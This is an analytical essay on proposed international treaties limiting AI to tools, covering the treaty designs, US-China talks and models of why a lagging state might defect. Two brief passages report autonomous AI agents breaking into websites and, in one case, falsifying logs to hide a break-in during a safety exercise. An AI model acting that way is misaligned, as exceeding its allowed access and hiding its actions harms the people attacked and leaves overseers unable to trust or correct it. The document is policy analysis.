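# Incentives for lagging states to defect from tool-only AI treaties

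## What a tool-only treaty would ban and allow

A tool-only treaty is a proposed international agreement in which states would give up building general artificial intelligence (AI) agents. These are AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision across most domains, at or above human level. States could still build tools, meaning AI systems that act under human direction within a bounded task or domain. Supporters want most of the benefits of AI without loss of control, the danger that a general agent acts against its builders' intentions in ways they cannot stop. One objection is that the state ahead in permitted tools when the treaty began might keep its advantage for as long as the treaty lasted. A lagging state might then come to see a forbidden general agent as its only way to catch up.

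No tool-only treaty exists, and no government is publicly known to be negotiating one. The idea comes from a few essays and one draft agreement. They differ on what states could still build, who would decide doubtful cases and when the ban would end. A lagging state would weigh those terms before deciding whether to join or stay.

### Tools and general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to ban full artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that matches people across the board, but Aguirre defines full AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the most capable humans in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt, and intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks.

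Systems with one or two of the properties would stay legal. Aguirre gives examples in *Engineering the future*, his chapter on tools on the Keep The Future Human website. An automated auction bidder acts on its own but can do little besides bid. A small language model can discuss any topic, but not very skillfully, and doesn't act on its own. AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, is superb at that one game. Systems that combine two properties are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre expects them to need "major efforts to manage".

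All three properties come in degrees, so the ban on combining them has no sharp boundary. Aguirre therefore adds a two-part test of human control. People must stay closely involved in what the system does and make the important decisions themselves. Where the system acts alone, its builders must guarantee limits on what it can do, giving a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

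Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, defines tool AI more simply, as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". This definition excludes AGI because nobody yet knows how to control it, so a general system that its builders had shown to be controllable could in principle qualify as a tool. Under Aguirre's scheme, the same system would still have all three properties, and he would leave humanity as a whole to decide later whether to build it. The two definitions classify most software in use today the same way. They could conflict after a breakthrough in control research, when one state might claim that its general agent had become legal.

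A protein-structure predictor is a tool by every definition. It takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns the protein's likely three-dimensional shape. It does this far better than any person but can do nothing else, and a scientist chooses the input and decides how to use the result. Tegmark apparently has this kind of system in mind when he writes that tool AI has already won a Nobel Prize.

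A self-driving car is harder to classify. The passenger picks a destination, and the car then makes thousands of decisions with no human involved, some of them matters of life and death. It has autonomy and considerable skill, but Tegmark still lists autonomous driving among the tools. The best reason to agree with him is that the car's domain is narrow. Engineers can count accidents per million kilometres and a regulator can set a maximum rate, which is roughly the guarantee that Aguirre wants.

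A coding model that runs in a loop with internet access is hard to classify. On its own, the model returns text in response to a request. A short program can give it a goal, run each command it writes, feed back the result, and repeat until the model reports success or someone stops it. With an internet connection, those commands can reach other people's computers. A programmer can use the model as a tool in the morning and leave it running as an agent overnight without changing the model itself. It can also do many kinds of work, since so much office and scientific work involves code and the web. Whether it counts as a general agent then depends on whether it performs at human level across *most* domains, and there is no agreed test for that.

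A treaty that regulated only models would miss the software loop that runs a model as an agent. Regulating the loop as well would require someone to monitor how people run their models. Tegmark expected this difficulty. He predicted that the first AGI would be a hybrid of a language model and other software, including long-term memory, code compilers and databases.

Frontier systems of late 2026 already work this way. They carry out long tasks over many steps, and people check only some of the steps, or none. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, a Straits Times preview of the November summit between the two countries' leaders, lists out-of-control agents among the risks that worry both governments. The American company OpenAI had acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The newspaper describes AI agents as "tools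 that complete real-life tasks online", so ordinary usage does not separate tools from agents. Current systems may not meet the definition of a general agent above, but they come close enough that a treaty's drafters would have to decide whether to make states switch them off, to restrict what they may do, or to leave them running and forbid anything stronger.

### The "open tools" design

Tegmark would let tools advance at full speed. Each country would write binding safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft, and companies could sell any tool that met them. The standards would be tiered, with few requirements for harmless products and strict ones for dangerous products. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer a quantitative safety guarantee. He compares this to jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and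 nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. For AGI, he would apply the rules to development as well as release, as governments do for biological work that could start a pandemic.

International agreement comes late in this plan. Tegmark argues that both sides would lose a race to AGI, so he expects the United States and China to restrain their own companies without a bargain. Their regulators would then align their standards, and the two governments would press the rest of the world to follow. Turning the plan into a treaty would add obligations to other states. If a national regulator approved the first general agent, as it does a new medicine, each state would judge its own proof of control, and a rival would have little reason to accept the result. A treaty would therefore probably need a joint body or a mutual veto.

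Tegmark also sets no limit on the computing power a state may gather for its tools. Aguirre supports powerful tools too, but he would put hard caps on the computation developers use to train and run AI systems. He would also impose strict liability on developers who combine all three properties, and protect those who build more limited systems from that liability. He expects companies under the caps to focus on making smaller systems better and more specialised.

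### The "frozen frontier" design

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft in fifteen articles that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is an American research organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft prohibits artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come earlier, before anyone builds an AGI able to automate AI research.

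A tool-only treaty would ideally limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Proposed treaties therefore limit the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal values, called parameters or weights, and the total number of arithmetic steps is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

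| Training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring; only techniques on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A well-funded university laboratory could reach the lower threshold. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10^22 FLOP in roughly a week, though they would need almost two years to reach 10^24. The upper threshold was already below the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had by then trained about thirty models with more than 10^25, beginning with OpenAI's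 GPT-4.

States could go on using all of those models. The paper concedes that many developers have released their models' weights openly, which makes it infeasible to stop people from running them. The cap on further training is meant to prevent large improvements, so the design freezes the frontier at the level it has reached when the treaty takes effect. The paper judges its proposal technically sufficient if governments adopt it at once. It also warns that if somebody has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or one that could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, by more invasive means. A treaty that took effect in 2027 would leave in service much stronger agents than existed when the paper was written.

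A cap on computation would also become less effective if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After *n* years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 3^n × 10^24 FLOP. In a little over four years, the computation required would fall a hundredfold, the same factor that separates the two thresholds, and a run small enough to escape monitoring could produce what the treaty had banned. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Some of this work would need review, and some would be illegal.

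The research article permits work on narrow AI applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. The training article lets the technical body make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe, and these exceptions can cover training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The United States and China form the initial Executive Council, which acts by consensus and can admit other members later. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions, including exceptions. Inspectors from both must approve in writing each training run in the monitored band, wherever it takes place. If China were the lagging state, it could therefore veto American projects. A lagging state outside the Council would have no veto and would need both countries' consent to train any medium-sized model.

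Under the draft, a state must give twelve months' notice to leave, and during that year the other parties may act to ensure it does not keep the means to pursue superintelligence. States outside the agreement may not own or operate the relevant AI chips. If anyone tries to build superintelligence, the parties may use sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. The halt could last for decades, until researchers have a several-year record of solving the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

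MIRI's draft limits computation and research but leaves room for narrow AI. It is not a pure tool-only treaty, and each would ban some things the other allows. If a company had trained the coding model before the draft took effect, it could still legally run the model in a loop as an agent, because the draft limits training and a loop changes none of the model's parameters. A pure tool-only treaty would ban the same arrangement once it reached human level across most domains. The developers of a new model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would need an exception under MIRI's draft, even if the model only answered questions. Aguirre would count such a passive system as a tool, at least if it stayed within his own caps.

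Either design would probably allow the protein predictor and the car. For a lagging state, the designs differ in how they treat general-purpose models. Under open tools, it could train larger models to catch up, provided they stayed controllable, but so could the leader. Under the frozen frontier, neither could, and the proposal lists the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks.

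### Where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to adopt the full agreement in one step. In the path MIRI sketches, the United States and China first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. They then set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and negotiate limits only after that. Governments have already set up something like these channels.

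According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. In May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new one, according to Xiao (2026) in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had held their first session by 24 September.

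The formal announcement followed Xi's visit to Washington that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council published nearly the same text with "AI" in place of "SI". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not refer to the superhuman systems in MIRI's draft. The quoted passages do not define an incident. The channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure and the victim suspected a deliberate attack, but it does not limit the building of such agents.

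Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. That phrase is close to Tegmark's definition of a tool, but the account attaches no restriction to it. Trump instead warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish joint guardrails, but the claim deserves caution because BigGo is a news aggregator and gives no terms, and the Chinese account mentions no such agreement.

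The most specific result concerns the military. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even a binding version would govern only one use of AI, so a state could build a general agent, keep it away from military command and still comply.

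Neither the September agreement nor the Shenzhen talks limit general agents, and official American policy leans against a ban. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called the same month for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, but her party does not hold the White House. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in December. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026), which reports on the preparations, lists United Nations reform and nuclear risk reduction, but not AI, among the subjects of a joint statement by the American, Chinese and Russian leaders.

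## The argument that a lagging state would break the treaty

Critics of a halt to advanced AI usually argue that a state would lose out by stopping while its rival carried on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It pointed to the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. That worry is about a leader losing its lead. The objection to a tool-only treaty concerns a state that is already behind, and it has five premises:

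1. A lead in tools gives the leading state power that it can use against the lagging state.
2. The treaty keeps the gap from closing by permitted means.
3. A general agent would close the gap.
4. The lagging state could build a general agent before anyone stopped it.
5. The expected gain is greater than the penalties and the danger.

The lagging state therefore defects, meaning that it breaks or leaves the treaty to build a general agent, openly or in secret.

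Premise 1 is true only if tools can coerce or weaken another country, as well as make their owner richer or healthier. Premise 2 is true only if there is lock-in, meaning the treaty's own rules prevent the lagging state from catching up legally. Lock-in is more likely under the frozen-frontier design than under open tools.

Premise 3 holds only if a general agent is worth more than the leader's tools and the leader does not respond by quickly building a better agent. The leader could do so if conversion is high, meaning that a lead in tools is also a lead in building general agents. Premise 4 depends on breakout time, which runs from the decision to defect until the state has a working general agent. This must be shorter than the time other states need to discover the project and act.

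Premise 5 holds only if leaders think loss of control is unlikely or will accept the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI concede in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a reckless government might try to build superintelligence if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the real odds are far worse.

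A government acts on what it believes, so a false premise can still lead it to defect. Karl Mueller makes a similar point about AGI and war in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, and advises a state that is ahead not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival.

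### How much power a lead in tools gives

If the leading state uses its tools to design a better cancer drug, patients in the lagging state may eventually take it too. The leader earns money from the drug and could withhold supplies in a dispute, but the drug itself does not weaken the lagging state. A lead in cyber operations is more threatening. A tool that finds unknown flaws in software helps its owner repair its own networks and break into other people's. A government can use it to attack a power grid or a ministry in peacetime and then deny responsibility.

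AI systems already have some of this ability. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide the break-in. A treaty might ban such autonomous agents, but a human operator could still use a similar model to find security flaws one at a time, and many definitions would class a model used this way as a tool.

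Intelligence analysis is also useful against a rival, though less directly. Tools that quickly sort intercepted messages and satellite images could show the leader where the rival's forces are and what its negotiators will accept. They would also help the leader notice a secret AI project. A lead in these tools could therefore give the lagging state more reason to cheat but less chance of succeeding.

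A government may not be able to tell from outside which kind of lead its rival has. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that a model developed to discover drugs could help someone engineer a pathogen, with no visible change at the laboratory. They add that AI programs for defending networks have much the same underlying design as programs for attacking them. A lagging state might therefore treat even a medical lead as a possible military one.

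The treaty might do little about this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) proposes a treaty on general systems and leaves narrow military systems, including drones and cyber tools, to separate agreements. Without those agreements, the leader could legally keep improving the tools that best support premise 1.

The leading state's power to coerce a nuclear-armed state would be limited. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, argues that even AGI would be unlikely to let its owner safely invade a country that could still destroy some of the invader's cities. The defender could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and if missile defences improved, it could find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, the same should hold for narrow tools, which are weaker than AGI.

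Fearon also distinguishes between problems that a computer can solve almost by itself and problems that require many people to change what they do. AI might produce a brilliant design for a swarm of military drones, but the army would still have to set up factories, train people and make thousands of small decisions, which would give a rival time to respond. Exploiting a newly discovered software flaw takes much less of this work, which is another reason to treat cyber operations as the strongest case for premise 1.

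However, Fearon's claim about nuclear deterrence covers only invasion and coercion over truly vital interests. The leader could still steal industrial secrets, disrupt services for a few days or win trade disputes. A lagging state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would have less protection. Its government might also fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which a country with a decisive AI advantage threatens another's survival. That work concerns AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, so the fear has a weaker basis when the leader has only tools.

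Premise 1 is therefore plausible for cyber operations and intelligence, weak for medicine, and probably does not hold for conquering a nuclear power. It could become stronger over several decades, because a state whose economy grows faster can afford larger armed forces even if its AI is entirely civilian.

### Four responses and three kinds of state

A lagging state that disliked the treaty could refuse to join it. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues note that all three acquired nuclear weapons. A state that refuses breaks no promise, but other states know from the start that it is outside the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, it would also lose its right to the relevant AI chips.

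The state could also join and later withdraw openly, as North Korea did from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The notice period in MIRI's draft gives the other parties time to act, so announcing a withdrawal would make most sense for a government that had already finished much of the work in secret.

A state could break the treaty while remaining a member by building prohibited AI in secret. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a proposed security processor that would let the owner of AI chips prove how it uses them. They warn that a government could still make some chips "go missing" and plausibly claim to have lost them. A secret project would likely take longer, though, because it would have fewer chips and people.

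The remaining option is hedging, which means staying within the rules while gathering the means to build a general agent quickly. A government could buy legal chips for its tool industry, train thousands of engineers and keep plans for combining its tools into something more general, while waiting to see whether the leader complied. A cautious government might prefer this to defection even if it accepted all five premises, so a motive to defect is not enough to show that a state would do so. Hedging can still damage the treaty because it shortens breakout time, and a leader that noticed the preparations might begin its own.

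These options are more realistic for some states than for others. A near-peer with its own chips and laboratories, most obviously China, could attempt any of them. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A mathematical model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the follower about six months behind the leader.

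A middle power with money but no frontier laboratory would have to buy chips abroad and recruit foreign researchers, and other governments could watch and obstruct both. It could hedge by building large data centres for permitted tools, but it would probably do better by bargaining for access to the leader's systems. Premises 1 and 2 might both be true for a poor state, and it could have the strongest grievance. But premise 4 fails because it couldn't build a general agent. Such a state could refuse to join, or offer land and electricity to someone else's project.

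The argument is therefore strongest for the near-peer, but it could come to apply to more states. As training methods become more efficient, a middle power might eventually be able to do what only two countries can do now, unless the treaty's limits on research slow that progress.

### When defection would pay

The premises are matters of degree, and a short formula shows how they combine. It compares the expected value of secretly building a general agent with the value of staying. The lagging state defects if

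(1−q)[(1−d)(pW + (1−p)L) + dD] + qC > V

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that others stop the project | 0.5 or 0.1 |
| d | Chance of loss of control if nobody stops it | 0.1 |
| p | Chance that a controlled agent restores parity | 0.4 |
| W | Payoff of parity | 1 |
| L | Payoff of building the agent and still failing to catch up | 0 |
| D | Payoff of catastrophe | −1 |
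| C | Payoff of being caught, including penalties | −0.2 |
| V | Value of staying in the treaty | Compared with the result |

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here only illustrate the formula. If a controlled agent has a 40% chance of restoring parity, it is worth 0.4. A 10% chance of catastrophe reduces this to 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26. If other states have a 50% chance of stopping the project, and the lagging state loses 0.2 when they do, defection is worth 0.5 × 0.26 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.03. If they have only a 10% chance, it is worth 0.9 × 0.26 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.214.

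Suppose that staying in the treaty is worth 0.15 to the state. The state then complies if q, the chance that inspectors find a secret project, is above about 0.24, and defects if it is lower. Inspections could therefore deter defection even if they would probably miss a secret project.

The result is also sensitive to d, the chance of losing control. If d rises from 10% to 30% while q stays at 0.1, the value of defection falls from 0.214 to about −0.04. Yudkowsky and Soares would put d close to 1, and no plausible value of p would then make defection worthwhile.

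Aarne and Petrie derive a similar condition for a broader AI agreement between two major powers. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and assume that if either side defects, the other abandons the agreement and a race begins. The agreement is stable if the product of three numbers is less than 1: the value of winning the race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the first defector's chance of winning. With winning worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state would defect only if it thought its chance of winning was above about 74%. They think quick detection could keep that chance nearer to 50%. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would fall to about 56%.

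The calculation assumes that the treaty preserves a balance of power that both sides value equally. A lagging state might value a tool-only treaty less. If the treaty were worth only 0.5 to it and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 74% to 37%. But the lagging state would also start the race from behind, so it should expect to win less often than an equal would, which makes leaving the treaty less attractive.

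The game in Roussel and colleagues' paper matches the lagging state's situation more closely. A frontrunner and a laggard each choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. In one possible outcome, called Subversion, the frontrunner pauses out of fear while the laggard races.

In a worked case from their formulas, the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to about 38% by racing while the frontrunner pauses. Subversion is the stable outcome if both governments believe that a catastrophe would be between roughly 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above that range, the laggard pauses as well.

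The laggard thus needs to fear catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will stop, which supports the objection. But the game has no inspectors or penalties, so it corresponds to a treaty with q at zero. In the model, a state that pauses can still win, because pausing means running a slower, safer programme, whereas a treaty would forbid both sides from finishing. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, including a single round of decisions and a race that ends with the first success.

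### What staying in the treaty is worth

A lagging state would not get parity without the treaty, even though parity looks better than a treaty that keeps it behind. It may instead face an unrestricted race in which the leader also builds general agents, and might expect to lose. Losing could harm it far more than the leader's advantage in tools would. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international relations from "anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means that no authority stands above states.

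In the same illustration, if the lagging state had a 20% chance of reaching parity by racing and the risk of catastrophe stayed at 10%, racing would be worth 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. This is probably too high, because it treats losing the race as no worse than failing to catch up under the treaty. A state that valued the treaty at 0.15 would prefer it to racing. But if q were only 0.1, joining and then cheating would be worth 0.214, so the state would do better to sign the treaty and then break it. Better inspections could remove that incentive.

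Cheating also looks attractive partly because the formula takes p as given. The lagging state's chance of parity is highest if the leader keeps complying until the agent is ready. Once the leader finds out, it may start its own project, as Aarne and Petrie assume it would. The lagging state would then be back in the race it joined the treaty to avoid, perhaps with a short head start. Being caught could therefore hurt it much more than a round of sanctions would.

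A risk-averse government has a further reason to stay in the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the United States and China would each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. A lagging state could apply the same reasoning to a treaty that guaranteed its independence and a modest share of AI's benefits.

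Any such guarantee is worth little if the leader might be cheating. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that without verification, each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, and think even limited trust, supported by inspections, would leave rational states with no interest in building superintelligence. On either view, inspections of the leader matter as much to the lagging state as inspections of its own laboratories. Inspecting the leader raises V, because it reduces the chance that the lagging state is complying while its rival races.

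V can also fall after the treaty begins. Aarne and Petrie distinguish between promises to respect a rival's sovereignty and promises to preserve the balance of power. A leader would much prefer to promise respect for sovereignty, which lets it keep growing. They expect a lagging state to want a promise to preserve the balance of power, and to press for it early, while it still has military and economic leverage. If it accepted only a promise of sovereignty and the gap kept widening, it could be much weaker years later and have less reason to stay in the treaty.

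## Whether the treaty fixes the leader's advantage in place

The gap in AI tools between leading and lagging states could last for decades without any treaty, because the leading state has more money, chips and skilled people. The treaty locks in only the part of the gap that its rules prevent from closing.

### When a gap closes

Suppose the leading state scores 100 on some measure of tool capability, the lagging state scores 70, and the leader's score grows by 40% a year. If the lagging state's score grows at a yearly rate *g*, the ratio of its score to the leader's after *t* years is 0.70 × ((1 + g)/1.40)^t.

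| Lagging state's yearly growth | Leader after five years | Lagging state after five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 538 | 734 | 1.36 |
| 40% | 538 | 376 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 538 | 260 | 0.48 |

At 60% growth, the lagging state catches up after about 2.7 years. If both states grow at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant, but the absolute gap widens from 30 points to about 161. At 30% growth, the lagging state almost quadruples its capability but still falls from 70% of the leader's level to 48%.

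Whether a government should worry about such a gap depends on the tool. A program that reads X-rays can't do better than reading all of them correctly, so two countries with good programs will end up with similar accuracy, whichever started first. Cyber tools have no such limit, because one side's tools work against the other side's defences and both keep improving.

The same gap can also be expressed as time, and researchers usually report the gap between countries in months. If the leader grows by 40% a year, a state at 70 to the leader's 100 is about thirteen months behind. If growth slowed to 10% for both, the same ratio would be a lag of almost four years. A lag that looks short during a fast race could become permanent under a freeze, because the lagging state would never reach 100 if growth stopped.

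### The gap in late 2026

Nobody has measured how far lagging states trail the leader in tools as a treaty would define them. Researchers mostly compare general models, and often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. The gap between open and closed models is a rough proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since the strongest open models are Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American.

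Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on the index, similar to the step from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Two models in its data allow a more direct comparison of the two countries. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level.

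The true lag may be nearly eight months rather than four. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the measured gap could be too large, since testers often run open models through outside companies that may not run them well.

Cyber operations matter most to premise 1, and the evidence on them comes closer to measuring a particular kind of tool. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks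 would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The two results suggest a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

That narrowing may not last. AISI notes that in April 2026 two closed American models made some of the largest jumps it has seen, and that its result does not predict whether open models will match them. British and American government testers later examined Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but fell well short of the leading American models on attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses a different index for cyber and gives a lag of six to seven months in October. It also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

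The difference in chips is much larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Older estimates differ because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 large systems and gives the United States about 75% of their performance and China 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's total at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by then, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

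These figures describe the inputs and general performance of AI systems, so they are weak evidence about tools. AISI warns against extending its cyber results to other abilities. A state could trail by seven months in language models and still lead in factory robots or self-driving cars, which depend on its own roads, factories and engineers.

### What moves the gap under open tools

Under the open-tools design, chips would be the leader's main advantage. American rules stop China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the Chinese manufacturer SMIC cannot print circuits as densely as TSMC of Taiwan does for Nvidia. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent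 of 23 million. It expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. If tool capability followed chip supply closely, China would be in the bottom row of the table.

Export controls could easily outlast a treaty on general agents. Tegmark argues against racing to AGI while blocking rivals' access to chips, but he doesn't say whether his own plan would end the existing controls. Washington could argue for keeping them because chips bought for permitted tools can also run military software or a secret general agent. A ban on general agents wouldn't remove the commercial motives for controls either. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, a US export rule requires that chip sales to China not divert supply from American customers,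 and members of Congress from both parties have promoted bills with a similar aim.

Export controls explain only part of the gap, and they change. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire recounts that the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful chip it had approved for sale there. The Chinese government then discouraged the purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that regulators require Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their overseas operations. A company that obeyed both rules would have almost nowhere to install the chip. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, which Epoch AI notes is generally legal under current American rules.

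Revenue could also widen the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that revenue and investment have let those two American companies expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole. Once they use most of the world's AI chips, though, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does.

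A tool-only treaty might also reduce the leading state's AI revenue. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) credits coding and agentic tasks with raising Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. A strict treaty could outlaw part of that business, and the state whose companies earn the most from it would lose the most.

Data from users should also favour the company with more customers, because it can see where its product fails. Chinese developers have many users but may learn less from each. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But when a business downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer may not receive any data. Self-driving cars could instead favour a lagging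 state with a large car market, which might collect plenty of driving data at home.

A lagging state can make up some of this by copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines what a company can do when a rival has ten times as much computing power. The company can reproduce published advances and hire people who know the rival's methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, several other developers produced their own within months. But the leader can copy too, especially from open models, and can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

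The more powerful method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. A much smaller version scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power needed for broad ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The leader can also prevent followers from distilling its best models by keeping them private.

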